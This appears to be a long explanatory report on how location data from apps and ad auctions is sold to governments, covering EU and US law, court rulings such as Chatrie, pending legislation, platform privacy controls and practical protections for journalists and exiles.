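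That argument might fail for a company that could easily buy a table linking advertising IDs to names. But a regulator would have to establish what each company could do, and an auction can send data to hundreds of them.

Another proposal would have let people refuse tracking once, for example in their browser, and required websites and other online services to respect that choice.

The EU's member governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they kept the current definition of personal data but want new rules on pseudonymisation, with technical guidance from the European Data Protection Board. They rejected the browser setting. They would also let websites use cookies without consent for more purposes, including measuring their audience, which could make some tracking easier.

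Businesses and civil society groups object for opposite reasons. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business organisation, criticises the governments for retreating from simplification in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. A coalition including France's Human Rights League (LDH) asked lawmakers in November not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simpler rules (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026)).

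The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027. Its political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament and the member governments must then negotiate a common text, and the current rules remain in force until they do. The Omnibus cannot remove the national security exception, because that comes from the EU's treaties, which only the member states can change.

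## How far does United States law protect people from government purchase of their data?

American police generally need a warrant to make a phone company or Google reveal where someone has been. No federal law clearly stops them from buying similar records from a data broker, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution forbids such purchases. Congress has done more to keep Americans' data from a few foreign governments than from US government agencies.

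Suppose the woman at the opposition rally lived in Denver rather than Budapest, and the FBI wanted to know where else she had been.

| Who holds the record | What it shows | Does the FBI need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone company | Which phone masts her phone connected to | Generally yes, since 2018 |
| Google, until it changed its system in 2025 | Her location to within about 20 metres, every two minutes or so | Generally yes, under a 2026 ruling |
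| A data broker | Locations that her apps or the ad auctions gave away | Unsettled, if the FBI pays for them |

### Deposit slips and phone masts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people and their "houses, papers, and effects". Since 1967, courts have usually treated an intrusion on privacy as a search if the person expected that privacy and society considers the expectation reasonable. Police searching for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant. A judge may grant one only if the police will probably find evidence, and the warrant must describe what they may search.

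Two Supreme Court decisions in the 1970s removed Fourth Amendment protection from much of the information companies hold about people. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer could not expect privacy in his deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would leave very little on a smartphone private, since most apps send data to a company.

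In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone-mast records. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. The records revealed far more than a deposit slip, and people do not really choose to share them, because they can hardly live without a phone. But the Court called its decision narrow. It did not decide whether police could take less than seven days of records without a warrant. It also did not consider "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security", in a passage quoted by the law professor Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*

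### Nineteen phones near a bank

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled the question about shorter periods. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras had filmed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in an area at a particular time. Google then searched its Location History database in three steps:

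- It gave police the movements of 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery, without their names.
- Police chose nine of the 19, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including places outside the circle.
- Police chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One of them was Okello Chatrie.

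An analyst with Webloc can carry out something very like the first two steps without asking a judge or Google.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on an optional service. Six of the nine justices held that it was a search. The majority pointed out that even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or show who attended a political rally, and that police can pick whichever hours interest them. It also doubted that users had made a real choice, because Google had repeatedly urged them to turn the service on without saying how often it would record their location or that the police might get the records.

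Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie did not own the data and that the police needed no warrant to get it, according to the ABA Journal.

The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant itself was valid. Two of them, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the police rather than a judge had chosen whom to look at more closely. If lower courts agree, police may not be able to use such warrants in their current form.

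Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020 and was the only company known to answer them. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and says it can no longer search the data for the police. Officers who want to know which phones were at a particular place now have more reason to buy location data from a broker.

### Is a purchase a search?

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. This view has a serious legal case behind it. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government compelled a company to hand over records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and courts have long let police use things that a private person found independently and chose to give them.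 The phone's owner also accepted the app's terms, and the records usually have no names attached. An agency might also reasonably argue that it should be able to buy the same phone location data that a hedge fund can.

One objection to these purchases is that a government agency, unlike a hedge fund, can arrest people. The person being tracked also loses just as much privacy when an agency buys the data as when it gets a court order. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (2026) argues that such purchases turn the Fourth Amendment's requirements "into a mere suggestion". A report to the Director of National Intelligence, dated January 2022 and made public in 2023, warned that commercial data could be used to identify everyone who attended a protest.

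*Chatrie* strengthens the argument against government purchases. The first records the police received in that case had no names either. The U.S. Supreme Court held that people do not give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", which makes it harder to argue that someone gave it up by accepting a weather app's terms.

But the opinion does not mention brokers, and each side can find support in its wording. In one passage, police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, a word that covers a court order but not a purchase. In another, they do so when they "acquire" the records, which covers both. Neither word settles whether buying records counts as an intrusion, because *Chatrie* did not involve a purchase.

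An agency might also argue that commercial data is too patchy to deserve the same protection. Webloc located the man in Abu Dhabi about 38 times a day, compared with the 101 times a day that Timothy Carpenter's phone company logged his location and the roughly 720 locations a day that Location History commonly recorded. This argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, because the Court said the amount of information does not determine whether something is a search.

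Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for a different reason, that Location History was Chatrie's property. Google's terms described the data as the user's own, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Few people have that much control over what an SDK in a weather app collects, so Gorsuch's reasoning might protect them less. However, the other five justices in the majority did not need his vote.

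Solove thinks *Chatrie* is the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century, but he answers "Maybe" when asked whether the government can still buy data from brokers. A court can settle the question only if someone knows about a purchase and can challenge it. Even if a defendant proves that a search was unlawful, a judge may admit the evidence if the police acted in good faith.

Foreign citizens living outside the United States have an even weaker claim. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. An Egyptian exile in Berlin therefore probably could not use the amendment to stop a US agency from buying her location data.

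### A gap in a law from 1986

Congress could require a warrant for purchases without waiting for the courts. The main existing statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, mostly forbids phone companies, email services and some online storage companies from giving customer records to the government without a legal order. But it lets them give records other than message contents to anyone else. The Act usually doesn't cover data brokers, so they can buy or collect similar records and sell them to the FBI.

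Phone companies have further duties under telecommunications law, which do not apply to a weather app. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, Techdirt reports.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate federal laws cover areas such as hospitals, banks, credit reports and children's data, but a company that collects data on an adult's movements through an app may fall outside all of them. Around 20 states have broader privacy laws.

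### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

The Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. In 2023 the House of Representatives added a ban on such purchases to the annual defence bill without opposition, according to a letter published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. Congressional leaders later stripped a similar ban from a 2024 defence bill, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access*. The House passed the Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

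The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data, so Americans would gain no privacy while their own agencies lost useful intelligence. That is a better argument for restricting other buyers too than for leaving American agencies free to buy the data, because those agencies can use it to deport or prosecute a critic who lives in the United States.

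In March 2026, about six months after ICE's current Webloc contract began, 72 members of Congress asked for an investigation into government purchases of location data. An investigation could show what agencies had bought and how they used the data, but it could not prohibit further purchases.

The proposed ban is now part of a larger bill, the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). The heading of the ban's section refers to purchases by federal law enforcement, while a summary from the office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, one of the sponsors, describes a ban on purchases by the whole federal government. If the ban covers only federal agencies, the Texas state police and county sheriffs could keep using Webloc. In 2025, Montana became the first state to limit police purchases of data.

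### Why the ban depends on a foreign spying law

Supporters of the ban have tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. This includes their communications with Americans, and the FBI can search the results for an American's messages without a warrant. Section 702 does not authorise purchases from brokers, but it expires unless Congress renews it, so supporters of the ban can ask for it in exchange for their votes.

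In 2024 the House came within one vote of requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The amendment failed on a 212–212 tie, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. The next deadline was in April 2026, and the two sides could not agree:

- **29 April:** The House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement. The bill also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which made it harder to pass in the Senate, Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reported.
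- **30 April:** Congress extended the law by 45 days instead, its second short extension that month, according to The Washington Times (2026).
- **Early June:** Another extension failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined every Democrat but one in voting against it, Common Dreams (2026) reported.
- **11 June:** The House also rejected an extension, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

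Many Democrats had withdrawn their support for extending Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The lapse did not end the surveillance, because the court that oversees it had already approved the programme for another year, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains. The approval runs until 17 March 2027.

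Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks, 2026) reports that campaign groups led by Demand Progress wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the plan. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who predicts "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. Senator Ron Wyden, who has campaigned for limits for years, says in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he has never felt so close to real reform.

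A short renewal could postpone that reform beyond the renewal's own expiry. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026) that the court's approvals last 12 months, so one granted on the last day of a six-month extension would allow 18 months of surveillance in total. She also warns that AI could get around the existing limits, which apply when an analyst searches for a particular American. A model that reads the whole database would not need to search for anyone's name.

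### Rules for foreign buyers

Congress moved faster on sales to foreign governments. A week after the House passed the Not For Sale Act, President Biden signed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. It forbids data brokers from selling sensitive data about people in the United States to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data includes precise location and records of what someone does online over time. A company counts as controlled if people or businesses based in one of the four countries own at least 20% of it.

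The Justice Department added a broader rule, most of which took effect in April 2025. It covers the same four countries plus Cuba and Venezuela, and applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. For most data, the rule applies only if a sale passes a threshold within 12 months.

| Type of data | The rule applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
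| Face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with an advertising ID | 100,000 people |

These thresholds suit a rule about national security, but they are high for protecting a small community of exiles. If a Chinese company bought location data from 800 phones belonging to Uyghurs in Virginia, and nothing else that year, the sale would fall below the location threshold. The 2024 Act has no minimum and could still forbid the sale, but only if the seller counted as a data broker. A company that collected the locations directly from its own users might not count as one.

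Neither list of countries includes Egypt, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which paid Twitter employees for critics' details. Both measures also mainly protect people in the United States, so they would not stop an American broker from selling China data on the movements of a Uyghur in Munich.

It is unclear whether the 2024 Act covers ad auctions. In January 2025 the campaign groups EPIC and ICCL complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Google was breaking the Act by sending Americans' auction data to companies in China and elsewhere. Google denies sending such data to companies it knows are connected to China. It could also argue that it sells advertising space and is not a data broker. The complainants' best reply is that bidders receive the data as part of a paid service, whether or not they buy the space. Only the FTC can enforce the Act, and a complaint does not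 oblige it to do so.

### Orders against one company at a time

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, and since 2024 it has used this power against several location brokers. Its order against X-Mode required the company to stop customers from linking its data to political protests or using it to find someone's home. The order against Mobilewalla, which had analysed data from the phones of Black Lives Matter protesters, bars the company from keeping data from ad auctions for any purpose other than bidding.

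That last restriction applies only to Mobilewalla, one of a great many companies that receive auction data. If it applied to every bidder, building a surveillance tool from the data would be much harder. The order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, which supplied data to US agencies, forbids most uses of data about sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. But it exempts some national security and law enforcement uses, so it could still allow the government purchases that critics most want to stop.

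The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule in December 2024 that would have treated many data brokers like credit-reporting agencies. Brokers could then have sold certain information only for purposes that credit-reporting law allows. The rule would have covered names and addresses taken from credit files, which companies can use to identify the person behind an anonymous profile. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under the Trump administration.

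California has gone further than the federal government in helping people remove their data. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to use one free website to ask every registered broker to delete their information, and brokers have had to process these requests since August. A broker that ignores them risks a fine of $200 per request per day, so ignoring 10,000 requests for 30 days could cost $60 million. But the system does not cover residents of other states or data that a company collected directly from its own users. It also cannot recall data that a broker has already sold to a police force.

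### Where American and European law each fall short

US and European law leave almost opposite gaps. EU law restricts the companies that trade in the woman's data much more than the intelligence service that ends up with it. In Denver, the Fourth Amendment restricts the FBI and the intelligence agencies, at least when they demand data, but a company can often collect and sell records of her movements if it does not deceive her and state law allows it.

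A European authority could punish a data broker for the sale to a government itself, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the broker had acted unfairly or deceptively. But Americans have a better chance than Europeans of finding out about such a purchase, because US federal agencies publish many of their contracts.

### Data a foreign state already has

A US court can order a data broker in Florida to destroy its records, but the same order to a foreign intelligence service would have no practical effect. US courts also may not hear a victim's case against a foreign government. An American citizen born in Ethiopia sued the Ethiopian government for allegedly infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because foreign states generally have immunity, and the exception he relied on requires the whole wrong to take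 place in the United States.

Authorities can still prosecute agents they can arrest, as they did with former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo, and impose sanctions on companies that help. They can also cut off new data, which makes an old file less useful for tracking someone's daily movements. But a home address remains useful until the person moves, and a list of the phones at a 2024 rally can still identify people who were there.

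## What would make this harder to do?

The measures that protect the most people stop data from leaving the phone, because nobody can recall a record once a broker or a government has a copy. Protection also reaches more people when they don't have to look for it. Most iPhone users refused tracking when Apple made apps ask them, but few people are likely to search their Google account for a similar setting. Sales bans, ad blockers and checks on advertisers take effect after some of the data has left the phone.

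### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have needed the user's permission to read the phone's advertising ID. If the user refuses, the app gets only zeros. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of 1,685 apps, one from before the change and one from after. They ran each version for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what it sent. For the newer versions, they set the phone to refuse all tracking.

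| What the apps did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the advertising ID | 26.0% | 0% |
| Contained at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Tracking domains contacted, on average | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The prompt therefore blocked the ID but did not remove the trackers. Nine apps used a substitute ID from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which calculated it from the phone's characteristics so that different apps could recognise the same phone. Apple's rules forbid this technique, known as fingerprinting. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, but some apps were still fetching Umeng's ID the following February, and others had added encryption that hid what they sent.

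Even so, the prompt seems to have greatly reduced the data that location brokers collect. *App Tracking*, a study of more than seven million phones, found that after the change some iPhones disappeared from one location company's records and others appeared less often. The drop was larger among people who visited sensitive places, so people with more to hide may have been more likely to refuse tracking. After hackers stole data from the broker Gravy Analytics, the security researcher Baptiste Robert said that iPhone users who had turned off tracking had not had their data shared, according to MacRumors' *Data Broker Hack Exposes Location Info From Millions of iPhone Users* (2025).

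A test on a single iPhone suggests that refusing tracking still leaves a good deal of data exposed. *Everyone knows your location* (2025) describes installing one free game, refusing tracking and switching off location services for every app. The game still sent out the phone's IP address and roughly correct coordinates, within the same postal area. The only difference between requests with tracking on and off was the advertising ID.

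Both findings can be true. A broker that organises its records by advertising ID can't file a location that arrives without one. A more determined buyer could try to link such records by IP address instead, which is easiest when a phone connects to the same home network every evening.

Android users can get much the same protection by deleting their advertising ID, which CPJ recommends in its safety guide for journalists. The only drawback is that they see less relevant advertisements. But Android doesn't require apps to get permission before using the ID, so users have to know that the setting exists.

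Advertisers objected to Apple's tracking prompt from the start. Their spending on Apple's mobile platform fell by about a third in June 2021, while spending on Android rose by more than 10%, according to data in MacRumors' *Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Causing Advertisers to Spend More Money Targeting* (2021). IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals, quoted Gil David, who buys advertising for clients, as saying, "Smaller businesses are a casualty."

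The objection that has changed Apple's consent prompt is about competition. Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts than other companies' apps, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) says Apple's rules hold back other companies and favour Apple's advertising business. Apple could address this complaint by asking users the same question about its own advertising, without making it easier for anyone to track people.

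Regulators and Apple have agreed to soften Apple's tracking prompt. In Germany, Apple must remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and give apps up to 4,000 characters to make their case, according to PPC Land (2026). *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania will have only the new version once Apple releases iOS 27.2. Apps anywhere in the EU will be able to ask again a year after a user refuses.

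The new "Reject" button could help users because it is clearer than the old one, "Ask App Not to Track". But someone with 20 apps could face 20 requests a year, and one careless tap would give an app the advertising ID. An exile in Berlin can avoid these requests by turning off the setting that lets apps ask.

### Which apps may know where a phone is

The US digital rights group EFF (2026) found four advertising SDKs that collect location by default once the user has given the app access to it. One of them, BidMachine, had stated that it did not collect precise location. EFF then observed two Android apps, QR Scanner (more than 50 million downloads) and GPS Speedometer (more than 10 million), sending exact coordinates to BidMachine. After EFF contacted the company, BidMachine corrected its documentation but did not change the default.

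Android lets people choose whether an app gets their precise or approximate location. Precise location is usually accurate to about 50 metres and sometimes to three metres. Approximate location covers about three square kilometres, which in a dense city could contain 30,000 people. A weather app works well with approximate location, but a navigation app doesn't.

Developers lose money if their users share only an approximate location or refuse to share it at all. InMobi, another of the four SDK makers, tells developers that ad space with location data usually earns more, and encourages them to request precise location even for apps that may not need it. EFF therefore wants regulators to pursue the companies that set these defaults as well as the app developers who accept them.

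### Google's switch for auction data

Auction companies could send bidders less data about each person. Removing the advertising ID and IP address should protect people more than blurring their location, which the mobile phone studies found helps only a little. A bidder might still see a phone at a rally and a phone in a flat that night, but couldn't easily tell that they were the same phone.

Google now offers something close to this in the United States. In March 2026 a federal judge approved the settlement of a class action in which users accused Google of sharing their data in auctions without proper consent. Google had to introduce a setting called the RTB Control, which removes IP addresses, advertising IDs and Google's own user IDs from bid requests and stops companies from matching their cookies for the same person. Google must keep the setting for three years, according to Bloomberg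 Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

The setting is off by default. PPC Land (2026) reports that the settlement covers at least 169 million people and that the plaintiffs' own expert assumed 8.8% would turn the setting on. That would protect about 15 million people and leave 154 million without it. The judge offered to base the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees on how many people used the setting, but they declined. She called the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent", according to MediaPost's *Google RTB Settlement Gains Final Approval*.

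Connecticut's attorney general supported the settlement because one choice would apply to all of a person's devices. But EFF points out that this choice works only for people who are signed in to Google or use a browser that accepts third-party cookies, which are themselves a tracking tool. It also doesn't affect auctions run by other companies.

Google could protect far more people by turning the control on for everyone. Publishers would object because advertisers usually pay less for space when they know less about the reader.

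### Bans on selling location data

A ban on companies selling precise location data does not depend on anyone changing a setting. Maryland and Oregon have such bans, but they are too recent for there to be good evidence of their effect.

How well limits on precise location data protect people depends largely on how "precise" is defined. California's privacy law covers data that can locate someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, or about 560 metres. Verve, whose SDK collects location by default, told EFF that it blurs locations to at least that distance, which suggests that a clear legal limit can change what a company collects. But companies can also tell from the limit how much detail they may still sell, and repeated rough locations can reveal a person's routine.

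A ban also does little about data that brokers have already sold or lost. MacRumors (2025) reports that the FTC ordered Gravy Analytics to delete its old location records, but that hackers had probably broken in by then.

Brokers and advertisers have an obvious reason to oppose a ban. A full ban could also make future investigations harder for journalists, who exposed this trade by obtaining samples of the data. Robert Flummerfelt, an investigative journalist, told CPJ that such benefits to journalists are no reason to keep the system.

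The main alternative, a warrant requirement like the one now before the US Congress, would restrict only US government buyers. It could protect the woman in Denver from the FBI but would not stop Egypt from buying data on the movements of an exile in Berlin.

### The police case for buying data

Police often start with a place and a time but no suspect, as they did in the Virginia credit union robbery. Searching commercial data can give them a short list of phones within minutes. Getting a warrant can be difficult before they have any leads. They can no longer get Google's location histories, and phone-mast records are much less precise. A foreign app company might take months to answer a legal request.

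Delays in getting records can also hurt victims. Police in Tucson bought their Cobwebs system to investigate sex trafficking, where someone may be in danger while officers wait.

Under existing US law, police can act without a warrant in a real emergency, such as a kidnapping. For other crimes, they could ask a judge to approve a search of location data from a small area around the scene, although the courts have yet to settle how such warrants should work after *Chatrie*. A warrant requirement would restrict police most when they have no crime to describe, such as when they want to list every phone at a lawful rally.

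Police would still lose some leads under the requirement. It is hard to judge how many, because the forces known to use Webloc have disclosed little about its results.

### Blocking the advertisement

An ad blocker can stop an infected advertisement from loading and block much of the tracking that comes with ordinary ones. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, often recommends blockers for this reason, and This Week in Security notes that the FBI does too. But blockers work in browsers, not inside other apps, and Google's Chrome has dropped support for uBlock Origin, one of the most popular blockers. Some publishers call ad blocking theft because readers get the article without the advertisement that pays for it.

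Apple's optional Lockdown Mode switches off phone features that spyware often exploits, though some websites and attachments then stop working properly. According to the advertising company AdEx, Coruna, an attack kit tracked by Google's security researchers, does not run if a phone is in Lockdown Mode or the browser is in private mode. Its makers apparently avoid these users because they are more likely to be security researchers, so part of the protection may depend on few people using Lockdown Mode. Lockdown Mode also wouldn't have helped the Al Jazeera staff whose Windows computers were attacked through advertisements.

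Checks on advertisers could stop an attack before it reaches anyone. *Google Blocked 5.1B Harmful Ads and Suspended 39.2M Advertiser Accounts in 2024* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google suspended more than 39.2 million advertiser accounts that year. The figure doesn't show how many bad advertisers Google missed. Discover-Tech, the company behind the advertisements at Al Jazeera, stayed on Google's list of vendors for about six years.

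Exchanges could require buyers to prove who owns them and which real businesses they advertise for, instead of relying on the buyers' own declarations. Small advertising agencies would have to do that paperwork too.

### Advertising without profiles

EFF wants behavioural advertising banned. Companies could still use contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page rather than the reader. For example, an article about marathons might carry an ad for running shoes.

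Estimates of what publishers would lose differ widely. In a 2019 experiment on 500 large publishers, Google disabled third-party cookies for some visitors and found that average revenue from those visitors fell by 52%. The same year, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti studied sales at a large US media company and found that having a visitor's cookie raised revenue by about 4%.

Google has a stake in the answer, and the second study covered only one company. The design of Google's study may also exaggerate the loss, because advertisers could shift their spending to visitors they still recognised. Advertisers made a similar shift in 2021, when they moved spending from iPhones to Android. If they could not track anyone, much of that money would have to go somewhere else. Some might return to publishers, but some could go to Google and Facebook, which know a lot about their own users and can place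 advertisements by subject.

Small advertisers have a stronger complaint. A shop that sells left-handed guitars cannot afford to advertise to everyone who reads about music. In 2022, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, estimated that losing data from outside Meta's own services would raise the typical advertiser's cost of winning a customer by about a third, and that smaller advertisers would suffer more.

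Critics reply that prices based on unlawful or unwanted tracking are a poor guide to what advertising should cost. They also point to the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, which gave up tracking cookies in 2020 and earned more from online advertising in the following months than it had a year earlier. But NPO is large and well known, and it sold its own advertising space, so it kept money that would otherwise have gone to intermediaries. A small exile news site might not get the same result.

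News publishers' own advertisements can expose their readers and reporters. Sebastian Meineck, an editor at netzpolitik.org, told CPJ that "media companies are part of the problem as long as they participate". An opposition newspaper could switch to contextual advertising without waiting for a ban on behavioural advertising, but it would take the financial risk alone.

### Two phones or thirty

A journalist can already make herself harder to track by deleting her advertising ID, refusing location access to most apps, blocking advertisements in her browser and asking data brokers to remove her records. She can also leave her phone at home when she meets a source, and ask the source to do the same.

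Journalists and their sources both have to keep their phones out of the advertising data. Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers security, told CPJ about meeting a source from a surveillance company. When the source realised that both their phones could be in the data, and that the company could probably work out they had met, the source "basically had a panic attack" and never spoke to him again.

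Larger movements find it harder to keep their meetings hidden, because one visible phone can be enough to reveal where a group meets, and police can then watch the place. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of keeping their phone out of the data on a given evening, independently of the others. Two people would both succeed 81% of the time (0.9²), but a group of 30 would all succeed only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

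Movements also have to recruit strangers, including people who have never changed a privacy setting, and they usually need to publicise what they do. A member with no phone can still appear in someone else's photograph, contact list or public thank-you message. Phones that protected everyone's privacy by default would help, but members would still have to agree on what to post.
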